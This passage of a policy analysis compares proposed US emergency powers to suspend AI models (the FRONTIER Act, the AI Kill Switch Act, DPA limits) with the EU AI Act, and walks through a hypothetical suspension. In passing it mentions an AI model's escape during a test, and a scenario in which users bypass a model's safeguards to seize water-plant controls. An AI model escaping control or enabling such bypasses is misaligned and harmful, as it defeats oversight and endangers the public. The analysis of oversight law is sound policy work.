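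California published its own recommendations on November 18. The Bureau of AI reports that they call for state safety standards, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap how far AI systems improve themselves. The governor-elect says he will work on them with the legislature from January. On November 19, three members of Congress outlined a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would allow officials to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

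The Bureau of AI objects that neither proposal, as summarized so far, specifies what evidence would show that such an emergency exists. Both are outlines, so the detail may come later. But if the final text doesn't specify this either, the legislature will have chosen who decides whether there is an emergency and left the criteria to that person.

Congress is also considering changes to the Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan House bill, would let the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The control could last one year, plus 180 days if the president reported to Congress that the extension was essential. The bill's chief sponsor, Warren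 Davidson, proposed the same limits in June in an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would add them to the annual defense bill.

These limits would do little for an AI company in Anthropic's position. They apply to control of a whole market, so the Pentagon could still order one company to put its contract first. For such orders, the bill's main change is that the president would have to consider them "necessary" rather than "necessary or appropriate". A declared emergency is a weak condition anyway, since roughly fifty are in force. The bill is stricter about ownership. It would stop the government from using the act's purchasing powers to acquire 15 percent or more of a company's shares, which would rule out a gradual takeover by that route.

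### Control through ordinary law in Europe

The European Union regulates frontier AI without declaring emergencies. The European Parliament and the member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

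Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If a test raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the danger. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

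The Commission can therefore do much of what Lutnick did, but under duties that every large developer knew about two years earlier. It does not need to claim an emergency, so it has no reason to exaggerate one. A European recall can last indefinitely, so ordinary law is harsher than a 45-day order in that respect. The justification is that the company broke a standing rule or its model failed a test, and the company can correct either.

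Europe's method is weaker against sudden dangers because the Commission may spend weeks requesting information and arranging tests. The EU AI Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover an escape like the one from OpenAI's test. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

Some Americans want the same foundation of ordinary rules. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition ranging from Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Such rules would make emergencies less frequent, because inspectors would find some dangers before release, but emergency power would still be needed for the dangers they miss.

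### The directive and two bills compared

| Question | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must officials give public reasons? | No, and they published none | Yes for final orders, with redactions; no for provisional ones | No |
| What must they establish? | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models | A preliminary judgment, then a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | That a listed incident has happened |
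| When does the order expire? | No end date | After 45 days at most, then every 90 days unless renewed | No end date |
| Who can review it independently? | Courts, on narrow grounds | A federal court, after a final order | A federal appeals court, from the start |
| What can the legislature do? | Nothing specific to the order | Four committees get a copy within three days; no vote | Congress gets a report; no vote |
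| Are companies treated equally? | It named one company; no comparison with rivals | One procedure for every frontier developer; no comparison with rivals | Covers companies earning at least $500 million from the technology; no comparison with rivals |
| Is speech protected? | No safeguard | No gag on the company; no ban on retaliation | No gag on the company; no ban on retaliation |

The directive does worst on nearly every question. Court review of it was narrow because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies. The bills have different strengths, which Congress could combine. The FRONTIER Act has better deadlines and a duty to publish, while the Kill Switch Act gets the company to a judge sooner.

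None of the three requires officials to check whether rival models pose the same danger, although Anthropic's main factual defense in June was that they do. The FRONTIER Act might weaken that defense. It excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which implies that information available from a rival AI model is not excluded. A company could point to the words "not publicly available" in the weapons clause, and a court would have to decide between the two readings.

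The First Amendment already forbids officials to punish a company for its opinions, but the company needs a judge to enforce it, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon in March. During the first 45 days, the FRONTIER Act lets courts hear only claims that the emergency section, or the secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. Read literally, that excludes a claim that officials used a valid power out of spite, though judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims from court.

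### A suspension under the FRONTIER Act, day by day

Suppose a company called Larch sells access to a model that it runs on its own computers. An independent inspector finds that users can bypass the model's safeguards and use it to take over the chemical controls of water plants. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a licensed inspector who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

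**Day 0 (Monday).** The referral arrives, and government testers repeat the result on a copy of a plant's software. The secretary decides there is no time to give notice and writes down why. He orders Larch to cut off public access to the model, but lets water companies keep using it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. He states he will lift the order once a new filter blocks the technique in a government test.

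**Day 3.** Four congressional committees have received the order and the preliminary basis for it.

On day 4, Larch applies for a hearing, and the secretary must give it everything he relied on. The clause has no exception for classified information, so officials may hesitate to rely on secret intelligence.

**Day 6.** Larch submits a filter and applies to have the order lifted. The secretary has 14 days to answer.

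On day 20, he must lift the order and publish his decision if the filter works. The process has taken about as long as the June directive lasted, but Larch knew from the start what it had to do.

**Day 34.** If he rejected the filter, the hearing must be over and decided by now. Suppose the hearing officer upholds the order.

**Day 41.** The provisional order lapses seven days after that decision, so the secretary signs a final order and publishes his reasons. Larch sues the next day, and the judge must set a schedule by day 52.

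The final order lapses on day 131 unless the secretary renews it. Three renewals would extend it past a year without a vote in Congress. Under Bruce Ackerman's schedule, an emergency lasting that long would have needed 80 percent of the vote from about the seventh month.

This works reasonably well if the secretary is honest and the company cooperates. The first problem would be speed, because attackers could use the technique over the weekend while the inspector was still preparing the referral. Only the largest developers would have such an inspector. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommend staffed hotlines, agreed triggers and regular drills. In one of their scenarios, employees at an AI company know that a new system is dangerous but do not know whom in the government to tell.

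The office in charge might also be unready. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new under secretary's tasks, which include writing rules, licensing inspectors, reading incident reports and advising on emergency orders. If the office had no testers on day 0, the secretary would have to rely on the word of the inspector or a rival company, as officials relied on Amazon's report in June. The Office of AI Security in the November version may fix this, if Congress funds it.

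The order protects water plants only from attacks that use Larch's model, and attackers could switch to any competitor's model that can do the same thing. If Larch had published its model's weights, people who downloaded them could keep using them, because the order binds only Larch, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. A developer abroad with no business in the United States would probably ignore such an order.

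The most serious failure involves a dishonest secretary. Suppose he dislikes Larch's chief executive and signs a provisional order on thin evidence in the week of a major product launch. If he lets it lapse on day 41 without issuing a final order, he never has to publish his reasons. No judge examines the evidence either, because court review of it begins only with a final order. Larch can complain in public, and Congress has a copy. But the company has lost six weeks of sales, and the secretary could suspend its next model too if he could point to materially different facts. Congress could close this gap by making the secretary publish the basis for a provisional order within a few days and by letting a judge review it from the second week.
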